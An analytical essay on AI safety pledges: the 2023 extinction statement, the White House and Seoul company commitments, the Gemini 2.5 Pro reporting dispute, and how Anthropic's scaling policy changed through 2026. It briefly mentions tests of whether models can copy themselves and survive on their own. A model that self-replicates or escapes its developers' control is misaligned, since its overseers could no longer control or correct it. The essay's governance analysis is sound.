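The word "alongside" does not commit the signatories to the view that AI is at least as dangerous as nuclear war, though that is a common reading. If a hospital director says that fire safety should be a priority alongside infection control, nobody concludes that she thinks fires kill as many patients as infections do.

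A signatory might think there is a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear war this century, which would kill a billion people, and a 1 per cent chance that AI will kall all eight billion. On her figures, nuclear war is ten times as likely and has a higher expected death toll, at 100 million against 80 million. She can still sign without hesitation, because both dangers are plainly large enough to deserve the attention of governments.

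The stronger reading is understandable, though. The drafters could have compared AI with asteroids, but they picked two dangers that almost everybody fears, and people reasonably take that choice as a hint about the size of the risk. The organisers encouraged this reading. They headed their press release "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", and in it Hendrycks asked for "the same level of effort" that the world had put into preventing nuclear war. Those claims came from the Center for AI Safety, however, and the signatories had put their names only to the sentence.

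Lazar and colleagues' main complaint was that the statement also gave no indication of when the danger might arrive. In 2023 the world was still dealing with a pandemic, Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat, and climate change, which the drafters left out, had very likely begun to be catastrophic. Lazar and colleagues suspected that most signatories thought runaway AI was some way off and would require a scientific advance that nobody could foresee. If so, harms that AI was already causing should come first. Hendrycks had a fair answer in the press release. He said that the public had not been paying attention to pandemics before COVID-19 either, and that it was better to build institutions early. AI has also advanced so quickly since then that the assumption that runaway AI is some way off is now much less reassuring.

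### From the sentence to the headline

The Associated Press headline *Artificial intelligence threatens extinction, experts say in new warning* (2023) turns a view about priorities into a view about what AI is doing. The BBC's version, that AI "could lead to extinction", is closer to the statement, since every signatory had to accept that possibility. Engadget's *AI presents 'risk of extinction' on par with nuclear war* adds a comparison of size that the drafters had left out, as does the opening sentence of Roose's report, which puts AI "on a par with pandemics and nuclear wars". The subheading of Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype* went furthest, describing the signatories as proclaiming an "extinction crisis", in quotation marks, although the word "crisis" does not appear in the statement.

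The statement was so short that journalists could print all of it, and most did. Unlike readers of the pause letter coverage, their readers could check a headline against the full text within seconds.

The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the statement, but two days after its release he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that the headlines had surprised him, because he did not think AI could cause human extinction. He had taken the sentence to mean that AI belonged in the same category as pandemics and nuclear weapons, "a risk worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over," and had thought the world could surely spend as much effort on AI as on future pandemics. "Clearly I should have focused on the word 'extinction,'" he wrote, adding that he should learn not to sign group statements. *AI Risks* (Schneier on Security, October 2023) criticised "doomsaying" and the technology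 elite that promoted it.

Schneier misread the statement even though he is a careful writer and it is only 22 words long. He relied entirely on the comparison, which is the vaguest part of the sentence, and overlooked its one definite commitment. The journalists who surprised him were right about that commitment.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, at the other extreme, has argued for many years that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. Sullivan's *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI?* quotes him explaining that the sentence sounds true both to people who think the problem is more or less under control and to people who expect AI to kill everybody by default. "That's a tent large enough to include me," he wrote. Scott Niekum, a roboticist at the University of Massachusetts, described a range of dangers to NPR, starting with harm to minority groups (Michigan Public, 2023).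 Hassabis stressed AI's potential for science and medicine, and said developers should apply the precautionary principle and take exceptional care.

All of these views except Schneier's are compatible with the sentence, so the drafters' plan worked. The statement is therefore good evidence that hundreds of well-informed people took the possibility of extinction seriously, but poor evidence of how likely they thought it was.

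Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared the statement and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully" at the matter. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter contrasted the mood in Washington with that of a few months earlier, when the White House press secretary had laughed at a question about extinction. It cited a new White House research plan that mentioned existential risk. But Lazar and colleagues pointed to the same plan as a sign that the idea had already gone mainstream, so the change can't be attributed entirely to the statement.

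### Executives who warned about their own products

Three chief executives whose companies were building some of the most capable AI systems in the world signed the statement on the same day. They said that AI in general carried a risk, and each could believe that the danger lay mainly with less careful competitors. Peter Hartree, whom Mowshowitz quotes, took them to be saying that "the activities of my company might kill everyone", which he thought unprecedented for a chief executive. Many people wanted to know why they had signed.

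Some critics suggested that the AI executives who signed were advertising, as critics had also said of the pause letter. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) cites its columnist Brian Merchant, who had written in March that for somebody in Altman's position, doomsaying about AI's terrifying power "serves your marketing strategy." The law professor Ryan Calo added that dealing with AI's effects on workers, privacy or the environment would cost the companies money, while guarding against the far-fetched danger of a machine that "wakes up" would not.

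Others suspected that the executives wanted to shape the law. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz recalled that social media companies had asked for regulation and then had a say when legislators wrote it. Altman had told the US Senate that month that AI needed government intervention, and he supported licences for the makers of the most advanced models. Large companies can afford such licences more easily than new ones can. Microsoft, whose chief technology officer also signed, had just proposed licences for powerful models and for the data centres that run them.

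The statistician Nate Silver thought the advertising theory made no sense, since few firms attract customers by announcing that their product could destroy civilisation. David Marcus replied that the announcement might attract investors, who would conclude that winning the race was worth an enormous amount of money. Haydn Belfield, a researcher on catastrophic risks, counted more than 250 university professors among the signatories, none of whom had a product to promote. His count is good evidence that the statement as a whole was not an advertisement, but it doesn't show what motivated Altman, Hassabis and Amodei.

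The three signatures don't show whether the executives were sincere, because a frightened executive and a cynical one would both have signed. Fears voiced before an executive had anything to sell are better evidence. In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Private statements would also help, since an executive who used the fear as advertising would have no reason to express it without an audience. Hendrycks's account that industry leaders confided their fears before they were willing to publish them is consistent with sincere belief, but he organised the statement and is not a neutral witness.

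Lazar and colleagues proposed a harder test of sincerity: if the executives believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might wipe everyone out, they should shut down their data centres at once. None of them did, and all three companies have gone on to build far more capable models. This is weaker evidence of insincerity than it seems, because someone who expects the danger to come later, or who thinks rivals would carry on without them, can be sincerely afraid and still keep building, whether or not they are right to do so.

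The executives' attitude to legislation is more revealing, because a law could restrict their companies. In 2024 OpenAI opposed a Californian bill, SB 1047, that would have made developers of the largest models write and follow safety plans. Amodei told the state's governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. In May 2025 Altman, who had supported licences two years earlier, told senators that requiring government approval before companies released powerful models would be disastrous. This change is evidence against reading his 2023 testimony as a firm commitment, and equally against the theory that he wanted licences to keep competitors out, since he would then have had every reason to keep asking for them. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause under certain conditions and removed the promise in 2026.

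The executives most likely believed what they signed and also found it convenient. Calo allowed for something like this when he granted that many signatories were sincere. But their belief has been a poor predictor of which restrictions they would accept, and nobody could have learned this from the statement, because the drafters had left restrictions out to get everybody to sign.

Krueger has since told Canada's parliament that the world was still not taking the steps needed to reduce the risk of extinction, and he asked for immediate action to slow or pause AI development internationally.

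## Pledges made to governments: the White House in 2023 and Seoul in 2024

In July 2023, less than two months after the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement on extinction, their companies made promises to the US government. Amazon, Inflection, Meta and Microsoft joined them. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September. According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies were taking immediate steps while the administration worked on regulation. Apple joined in July 2024.

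The pause letter was a request and the extinction statement an opinion. These companies told a named recipient what they themselves would do. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments, which in short are to:

1. test models by internal and external red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses;
2. work toward sharing information about risks with other companies and governments;
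3. invest in protecting unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone with a copy can use to run it;
4. give outsiders incentives to find and report flaws;
5. develop and deploy ways for users to recognise audio and images made by AI;
6. publicly report what models can do, where they fall short, and what people should and should not use them for;
7. prioritise research on the risks of AI to society;
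8. develop and deploy advanced AI to help with society's greatest challenges.

Some of these pledges are much easier to break than others. Anyone can check whether a company has published a report, but a company that pledges to "work toward" sharing information can go years without sharing any and still not break its pledge. The eighth pledge commits companies to building advanced AI, which they already planned to do.

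The companies promised to test their models and to report, but none promised to hold back a model that failed its tests. Readers can easily miss this because the White House wrote in its introduction that AI companies have a duty to the public to release only safe products. Fortune (2023) opened its report in much the same way, describing safeguards "meant to ensure" that products are safe before release.

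Where a commitment mentions particular models, the companies limited it to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which then included GPT-4 and Claude 2. "Current" could mean July 2023, in which case the limit covers almost every leading model since, or the date of each release, in which case it excludes any new model that is less powerful than the best one already available. For the companies that joined in September, the White House changed the limit to models more powerful than the company's own best. The commitments were to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. The next administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI but did not undo the commitments.

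President Biden called the commitments "real" and "concrete". Fortune reported on the first day that they did not settle who would audit the companies or hold them accountable. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, made the same complaint in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). EPIC, a sceptical specialist reader, also understated two of the promises. It summarised them as "exploration" of rewards for reporting flaws and "research into" watermarking, but the companies had committed to establishing such rewards and to developing and deploying watermarking systems.

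### Turning a commitment into a score

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the companies kept their commitments. The commitments include no test of success, so the researchers turned each of 30 excerpts from the text into a yes-or-no question, which they called an indicator. They answered the 30 questions for each of the 16 companies, 480 answers in all, using what the companies had published about themselves up to the end of 2024. Two of the four researchers answered every question separately, and all four settled the disagreements together.

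OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 76.7 and Microsoft with 73.3. Apple, which had joined a year after the first group, scored lowest, with 13.3. The best figure to use for the average is 53.3 per cent, which appears in the results of the conference paper by Wang and colleagues and matches the published table of scores. The paper's abstract gives 54 per cent, the abstract on the publisher's web page gives 52 and the longer preprint gives 53.

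In the commitment on model weights, for example, the companies promised to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property and named three measures, each of which became an indicator in the scoring.

| Words of the commitment | What earned the point | Who earned it |
|---|---|---|
| "storing and working with the weights in an appropriately secure environment" | Security controls for the weights themselves. Good cloud security in general was not enough. | Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
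| "establishing a robust insider threat detection program" | A programme that covers the company's models or AI services | Anthropic |
| "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it" | Limits specific to weights. Limits on data or code were not enough. | Google, Microsoft, OpenAI |

Anthropic earned the point for insider threats because its safety policy indicated that it had a programme to address them. It missed the point for access because the policy described tools for managing access but did not specify that they restricted access to weights. It scored two points out of three, or 67 per cent, the same as OpenAI and Microsoft. Nvidia and Salesforce both scored zero because, although they provide such security services to customers, neither had made clear that it used them to protect its own models.

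The table contains eight points out of a possible 48, or 17 per cent, and eleven companies have none. These figures match the abstract, but the average in the results section is 22.9 per cent. The difference is entirely due to Palantir, which mostly builds software around other companies' models and so has few model weights to protect. The researchers' text lists it among the eleven companies with zero, but the tables in the longer version give it all three points by default because, as far as the researchers knew, it was not a frontier developer. Nobody had settled in 2023 whether a company with few weights can keep a promise to protect them, and the answer changes the average by six percentage points.

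Some of the indicators are stricter than the wording of the commitments. The companies promised to set up rewards for people who report flaws, "or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs", which ordinarily means that either would be enough. The researchers treated these as two separate indicators, so five companies that had done only one, including Google and Meta, scored 50 per cent. If either had been enough, the average for this commitment would have been 50 per cent instead of 34. The companies also agreed to join a forum that "can facilitate" the exchange of information about new risks. That describes something a forum might do, but the researchers made it a requirement, and nine companies failed it.

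Other indicators are lenient. All sixteen companies earned the point for reporting what their models can do, which companies do anyway to sell their products. Companies got full marks for labelling audio and images even if they don't produce any. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although the researchers noted that encryption prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation on its platforms.

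The scores also depend on the chosen weighting. Seven of the 30 indicators concern public reporting, while only two concern rewards for finding flaws. If each of the eight commitments counted equally, the average would fall to 49 per cent and Microsoft would overtake Google.

The two scorers gave the same answer to 363 of the 480 questions, or 75.6 per cent. The companies earned about half of all the points, so two people awarding points at random at that rate would agree about half the time. The scorers were therefore roughly midway between chance and complete agreement. Both had studied the text closely, so readers with less time would probably not agree more often. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the wording of the commitments.

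### What the companies reported when asked

In December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, asked the signatories what they had done to meet their commitments, and later published the correspondence. Schrantz (2025), replying for Amazon, wrote that the company continued to invest in safety and security "in line with those commitments". She described red-teaming and invisible watermarks in some detail. On security, she wrote about protecting customers' data, but Amazon had promised to protect model weights.

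Michael Appel went through all eight commitments for Google. Under information sharing, he listed Google's signing of the Seoul commitments. This is odd evidence, since it uses one pledge to show that the company was keeping another.

Bailey Ghashghai of Inflection reported that the company encrypted its weights and allowed only authorised staff to handle them, after additional background checks. She said Inflection was "exploring ways" to have independent experts test its models, had no formal watermarking system yet, and planned to publish regular reports on what its systems could do. By its own account, then, Inflection had not yet kept some of its commitments eighteen months after making them, unless the limit on their scope excused it because its models were not ahead of the industry.

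Courtney Bowman wrote that Palantir had focused on "the spirit of these commitments", since most of them were meant for companies that develop foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others build products on. This is reasonable, but it makes the promise very hard to break, because a company can point to almost any responsible conduct as evidence that it kept a promise whose terms barely apply to it.

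Specialists who assessed particular promises often disagreed with the companies, and sometimes with each other. Meta said it had met the commitment on information sharing by publishing documents about its models, but Wang and colleagues gave points only for information beyond what was already public. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman objected that OpenAI's reward scheme excluded flaws in its models. He also thought the commitment was worded loosely enough that a scheme with many such gaps "arguably complies with the commitment". Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI both points for that commitment, citing a document from 2023.

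Transformer also asked Meta why it did not appear to test whether its models could copy themselves, one of the dangers to which the companies had promised "significant attention". A spokesperson said Meta did not test for this specifically but did test for autonomous hacking, which could be a precursor. It is unclear whether that counts as significant attention.

Anthropic published a page listing each of its voluntary commitments beside the actions it had taken, which was more useful than any of these replies. Readers may still think the actions inadequate, but they can see what Anthropic believes it promised.

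### When silence counts as failure

Inflection scored zero for protecting its weights. If Ghashghai's account is accurate and was already true in December, the company probably deserved two of the three points. Wang and colleagues could not have known this, since she wrote two weeks after their cut-off date and they used only what companies had published.

A zero in their study therefore means they found no public document showing that a company had done what it promised. Counting this as a failure interprets the promise as including public disclosure. The companies had agreed to publish reports on their models, including how they red-teamed them, but not to publish how they guarded their weights or what they told governments. The researchers acknowledge that some companies may have kept their promises in those two areas privately.

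There is still a good case for scoring silence this way. The companies made the promises in public, partly to earn the public's trust, and people cannot base trust on work they cannot see. The rule is also the same for everyone, and companies can raise their scores by publishing more. At least one company had met each of the three indicators on weights in public, so companies can disclose something without helping thieves.

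Incentives are another reason to score undisclosed practices as zero. Two companies might publish nothing about their security, though one guards its model weights well and the other doesn't. If researchers leave both scores blank, the careless company has no reason to change. If they give both a zero, the careful company has a reason to publish, and the careless one can catch up honestly only by improving its security.

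But it is unfair to fault anyone for breaking a promise they did not make. Companies may also have good reasons for silence, since details of a security system can help an attacker, and a company may not be free to reveal what it has shared with a government. The rule may also favour large companies that publish a great deal. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74.4 per cent, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent, and the September group 44.6. Wang and colleagues suspect that the business practices of the early signatories fit the commitments better. They may be right, but the pattern would look similar if those companies simply documented more of what they did.

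The method could also give companies too much credit. Researchers accepted companies' published descriptions as evidence, so a company could earn a point by describing security measures that nobody had inspected.

On balance, the scores are a good measure of how much the companies had disclosed but a poor one of how many promises they had kept. A newspaper reader who saw the average would naturally conclude that AI companies had kept about half their promises, which the study cannot establish. Adding "unknown" as a third possible answer would have distinguished the companies that had visibly done too little from those that had merely kept quiet.

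### What the companies undertook at Seoul

The UK government published *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 21 May 2024, during a summit it co-hosted with South Korea. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, has a copy of the text with the first sixteen signatories. Nine of them had also made commitments to the White House. The other seven were xAI, Mistral, Samsung, Naver, G42, the Technology Innovation Institute and the Chinese company Zhipu. More organisations had joined by February 2025.

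The companies undertook to "develop and deploy their frontier AI models and systems responsibly". They agreed to demonstrate this by publishing, before the next summit in France, a safety framework describing how they would handle severe risks. California has since made such frameworks compulsory for the largest developers. The companies also repeated the eight White House commitments in condensed form, now calling them "current best practices".

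The new material is in eight numbered paragraphs. Companies "will" assess the risks of a frontier model, including before deploying it, and set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. They will "provide public transparency" on how they are doing this. But much of the detail has a weaker verb or a qualifier. Companies "should" consider the results of outside evaluations in their risk assessments "as appropriate", a phrase that occurs four times. They may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or if it would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They may change their approach if they publicly explain why.

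Paragraph IV contains a promise missing from the White House list. "In the extreme," companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. In Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, Yoshua Bengio particularly welcomed the companies' "commitments to halt their models". He read the text correctly, but each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", so a company that sets them high enough will never have to stop.

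Anyone scoring these promises as Wang and colleagues scored the earlier ones would find that only one, to publish a framework, has a date. The drafters tried to make the duty measurable by adding that it "should be possible to assess" whether a model has crossed a threshold, but they did not specify who should be able to assess it.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report and announced that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later there was still no report, and *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) said that Google had not answered direct questions about whether British or American government testers had examined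 the model.

In the meantime, Tulsee Doshi, head of product for Gemini, had told TechCrunch that the report was missing because Gemini 2.5 Pro was an "experimental" release. According to TIME, she explained that Google makes such limited releases to collect feedback, and publishes its safety tests when the finished product comes out. But a few days earlier Google had opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users, writing on X that it wanted to get its most intelligent model "into more people's hands asap".

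Google then published the documents in stages. On 16 April, 22 days after the release, it relabelled the model a "preview" and issued a model card, a document describing how a company built and tested a model. The card was six pages long by Fortune's count and eight by TIME's, and it did not mention outside testers. On 28 April Google added 17 pages on specific evaluations, in which Google's testers had found "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking. The new version mentioned "third-party external testers" but did not name them. The further technical reports that Google published up to June did not name them either.

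In July the British minister Feryal Clark answered a parliamentary question about Google's compliance. She wrote that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements", and that the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, was in discussions with all the major developers (Parallel Parliament, *Google*, 2025).

PauseAI UK's open *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), published on 29 August, accused Google DeepMind of a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments and "a troubling breach of trust". PauseAI is a campaign group that wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, and its volunteers gathered 63 signatures by emailing their representatives. Press reports described the signatories as about 60 British lawmakers or parliamentarians, which is accurate but might lead readers to overestimate the letter's support at Westminster. Fourteen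 were members of the House of Commons and 22 sat in the Lords, two of them as bishops. The other 27 belonged to the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) quotes a Google spokesperson, who replied that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made at Seoul. The spokesperson said that Google's models, including Gemini 2.5, go through "rigorous safety checks" during development, some of them by the AI Security Institute and other outside testers. Google told TIME that it had given the institute access to Gemini 2.5 only after the release on 25 March, though most readers would conclude from the spokesperson's statement that the institute had checked the model before then. Google also now named three of its other outside testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

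### Whose reading fits the words

The letter's signatories have their strongest case under paragraph VIII, in which companies promised to explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part in assessing their models. The words "if at all" allow a company to use no outside testers, but it must still say so. Google said nothing about government testers when reporters asked in April, and apparently gave a clear answer only when the letter was about to appear, five months after the release.

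The signatories' reading seems better, because a promise to explain something is worth very little if the company can decline to answer a direct question about it. Google could correctly reply that it promised to explain in general how outsiders take part, not to list them for every model, and that the promise has no deadline.

The campaigners' complaint about the delay is weaker. The companies promised at Seoul to assess risks before deploying a model, which Google maintained it had done, but they set no date for publishing the results. The campaigners seem to have known this. *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, PauseAI's background paper for the letter, claims that Google "explicitly" violated paragraph VIII but violated only "the spirit" of paragraph I. The letter is less careful. It lists safety tests with input from independent evaluators, "as appropriate", among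 the things Google had "explicitly committed" to, whereas in the Seoul text companies "should" consider the results of such evaluations.

The wording of the pledge hardly forbids giving the AI Security Institute late access, though doing so looks bad. Paragraph I mentions evaluations by a company's "home government", which the drafters defined as the government of the country where it has its headquarters. For Google, that is the United States. The paragraph includes other official bodies only if the home government deems them appropriate. Google therefore did not promise to let British officials test its models first, though it is easy to see why a reader might think so, given that Britain hosted the summit.

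The Seoul text makes no exception for experimental releases and does not define deployment. The letter's signatories argued that if anyone on the internet can use a model, its maker has deployed it "in every meaningful sense". This is surely right about a model with hundreds of millions of potential users. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, compared Google to a carmaker that asks the public for feedback when the brakes fail. Yet whether the release counted as deployment matters less than the argument over it suggests, because Google said it had tested the model before releasing it under any label, and the Seoul signatories had tied testing, but not publication, to deployment.

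The complaint about timing would have had a better basis in the White House commitments, in which Google agreed to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". A release to every free user is public, whatever the company calls it, and a model that beat its rivals on the usual benchmarks was almost certainly within scope, as Nolan and Kahn pointed out in April. That promise has no deadline either, but it ties the report to the release.

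The campaigners' demands are perhaps the best guide to what the Seoul text lacked, since the campaigners would not have needed to ask for anything the companies had already promised there. They asked Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model, to publish a timetable for its safety reports, and to name the outside testers of each model along with the dates of their work. An observer could check each of these by looking at dates.

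Readers would have struggled to follow this from the press coverage. Both Nolan and TIME dated the summit to February 2024, but it took place in May. They also reported that companies had promised to "publicly report" their risk assessments. In the commitments, that phrase applies to a model's capabilities, limitations and uses. The assessments fall under a promise of transparency, which allows exceptions where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets. The April article had quoted those exceptions almost in full.

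### The other companies that signed

Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that his group had focused on Google because DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but that it was worried about other companies too. Reports from 2025 suggest this concern was justified. OpenAI published its safety report on Deep Research 22 days after releasing the tool that February, the same delay as for Google's first model card. Meta's report on Llama 4 contained about as little detail as Google's. On this evidence, xAI had the worst reporting record of the four, because at the end of August it still hadn't published a safety report on Grok 4, which it had released in July.

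OpenAI also declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was "not a frontier model" because the company's reasoning models did better on many benchmarks. In Seoul, the companies had defined frontier AI as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", and OpenAI's argument fits that definition fairly well. The argument also means that a company need not publish a report on a very capable model if it has already released a better model.

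The record on safety frameworks is better. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all published one before the summit in France. This was the promise with a deadline, and a company could keep it by writing a document.

The promise that Bengio welcomed is much harder to judge. A company may keep releasing models because none of them has come near a threshold, because its safeguards have brought the risks back down, or because it set the threshold too high or checked its models too casually. Outsiders would see another product launch in each case.

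## Anthropic's promise to pause, and its removal in 2026

Anthropic promised to pause under certain conditions in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit. The promise was far more detailed than those companies made at the summit. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), count eleven other companies that later adopted similar frameworks. Both work at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, but they wrote in a personal capacity. Anthropic removed the promise in February 2026. People who had followed the policy from the start then disagreed about whether the company had broken its word, partly because some of them thought it had never made such a promise.

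### How the promise worked

An if-then commitment is a pledge to take a stated safety measure, or stop, if a model reaches a stated capability. People with very different expectations can support the same one. For example, a company might pledge, "If our model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, we will stop training until thieves cannot copy it." Someone who expects such a model next year will strongly want this pledge, and someone who thinks no model will ever have that ability can also accept it, because she expects it never to take effect.

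Anthropic (2023) based its commitments on AI Safety Levels, loosely copied from the US government's levels for dangerous biological materials. It put Claude 2, its best model at the time, on level 2. A model would belong on level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks testing whether it could copy itself and survive on its own. Before training such a model, Anthropic would protect the weights well enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal them. It would release the model only if leading experts attacked it for dozens of hours in each dangerous subject and failed to get seriously useful help.

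Nobody can test a model continuously during training, so Anthropic built in a margin. It would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods, and set the tests to trigger at about a sixth of the level that worried it. Suppose the danger begins at 600 units and the tests trigger at 100. A model at 99 units would not trigger them, but it would at its next test, at 396 units, still well short of 600. If the tests triggered only at 200, a model could pass at 199 and reach 796 before the next test.

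If a model set off the tests and the safeguards for the next level were ready, training could continue. If not, Anthropic would pause training and check whether the tests had been too cautious. If the danger was real, the pause would last until the safeguards were in place. If the model had already passed the next level, staff would lock away the weights and senior managers would decide whether to delete them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

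The company summed this up in bold type on the second page, saying it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability to comply with the safety procedures. The detailed rules required it to stop training if its security was inadequate, and to hold back a release if its protections against misuse were inadequate. The "and/or" therefore did not let the company respond to inadequate security by delaying a release while it went on training.

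### The clauses that let Anthropic change its mind

Under the 2023 policy, the board had to approve any change to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in governing the company, and Anthropic had to publish the change before acting on it. The company expected "most updates to this process to be incremental", such as adding a level or adjusting a test. It could imagine substantially loosening the policy only in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help prevent it. Even then, it would consult governments first.

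Ordinary competition did not count as an emergency. In a footnote about measuring risk, Anthropic wrote that the danger from other companies' models "does not mean it is acceptable" for its own models to be dangerous too.

An escape clause lets the maker of a pledge depart from it under stated conditions. The usual argument for one is that the world may be no safer if a careful company stops while a careless one carries on. METR, the non-profit that introduced responsible scaling policies, suggested in 2023 that companies could include an exception for this case.

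Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) included a footnote allowing the company to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent ones. The reason given was that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk, including its own share, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

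This exception was much broader than the one for rogue states, and it could defeat its own purpose if every company had one. Suppose two equally advanced companies would each stop at a certain threshold if the other did, but each has a clause that releases it when the other is about to pass the threshold without safeguards. If each expects the other to use its clause, both are released and both go ahead, although neither wanted to. To prevent this, someone has to establish what the competitor is really going to do, and in Anthropic's version that would be Anthropic itself.

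Readers of the 2024 policy could easily have missed the exception. In the first sentence of the summary, Anthropic called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The exception was in the eighteenth footnote, on page 12.

### The dispute over level 4

In 2023 Anthropic had not yet defined level 4, which it called ASL-4. It promised to do so before it trained a level 3 model, but it worded the promise in two ways. In one passage it committed to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", and in another it committed only to define the tests for level 4. According to a footnote, a level primarily meant a set of safety measures, so the first wording required Anthropic to specify how it would protect a level 4 model, while the second required only a way to recognise one.

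When Anthropic switched on its level 3 safeguards in May 2025, critics accused it of having abandoned this promise. Anthropic had already replaced the promise in the 2024 version with a statement that it was still working on the thresholds for level 4. Anthropic's (2026) version history shows that it added some in March 2025, including one for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme. So it had described capabilities beyond level 3 before it declared that a model might need level 3 protection. But Williams and Freund point out that it never clearly defined the safeguards for level 4. Anthropic therefore did not do what the broad wording of 2023 promised, although it had formally replaced that wording by 2025.

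Another change from the same month is harder to defend. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the level 3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against any sophisticated insiders. Previously it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic called this a minor revision, and it may have been realistic about what any company can do against its own engineers. Still, Anthropic relaxed the standard in the same month it announced that it was applying it, and people ask for advance commitments largely to prevent companies from doing this.

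### What version 3.0 removed and added

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its level 3 safeguards in the first group. Stronger measures, such as security that could keep out state-backed thieves, are now recommendations, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

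| Version | If Anthropic's safeguards are not ready | If competitors go ahead without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | It pauses training or delays release. | No exception, apart from an extreme emergency |
| 2024 | It finds an interim safeguard, or withdraws the model or deletes the weights. It pauses training of equally capable models until security is adequate. | It may lower its own safeguards if it admits the risk and presses for regulation. |
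| February 2026 | It reports the risk and explains why it is going ahead. It delays only in certain competitive situations. | It has no duty to stop. |

Anthropic introduced two kinds of document to make up for the change. It will publish a risk report every three to six months, covering its released models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. Each report will assess how dangerous the models are and explain why Anthropic thinks their benefits justify the risks. Anthropic must get outside review only if a model could roughly double the pace of AI progress and it has redacted the public version of the report so heavily that readers can't judge the conclusions. The other document, a Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals such as research into unconventional ways of protecting model weights. Anthropic describes these as "not hard commitments but rather public goals".

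An appendix still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or is about to have, a model that could double the pace of progress, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. Anthropic will then delay until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards and Anthropic needs time to match them. The company conceded that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

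In April Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but a company doesn't need a policy to do that. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026), Anthropic still declines to commit to carrying out the industry-wide measures on its own.

Williams and Freund note that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors had weaker ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors do, or if it is clearly ahead. Both policies depend on what other companies do, but Anthropic falls back on its starting point when nobody is sure what the others are doing, which is most of the time because the industry is secretive.

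### What people thought Anthropic had promised

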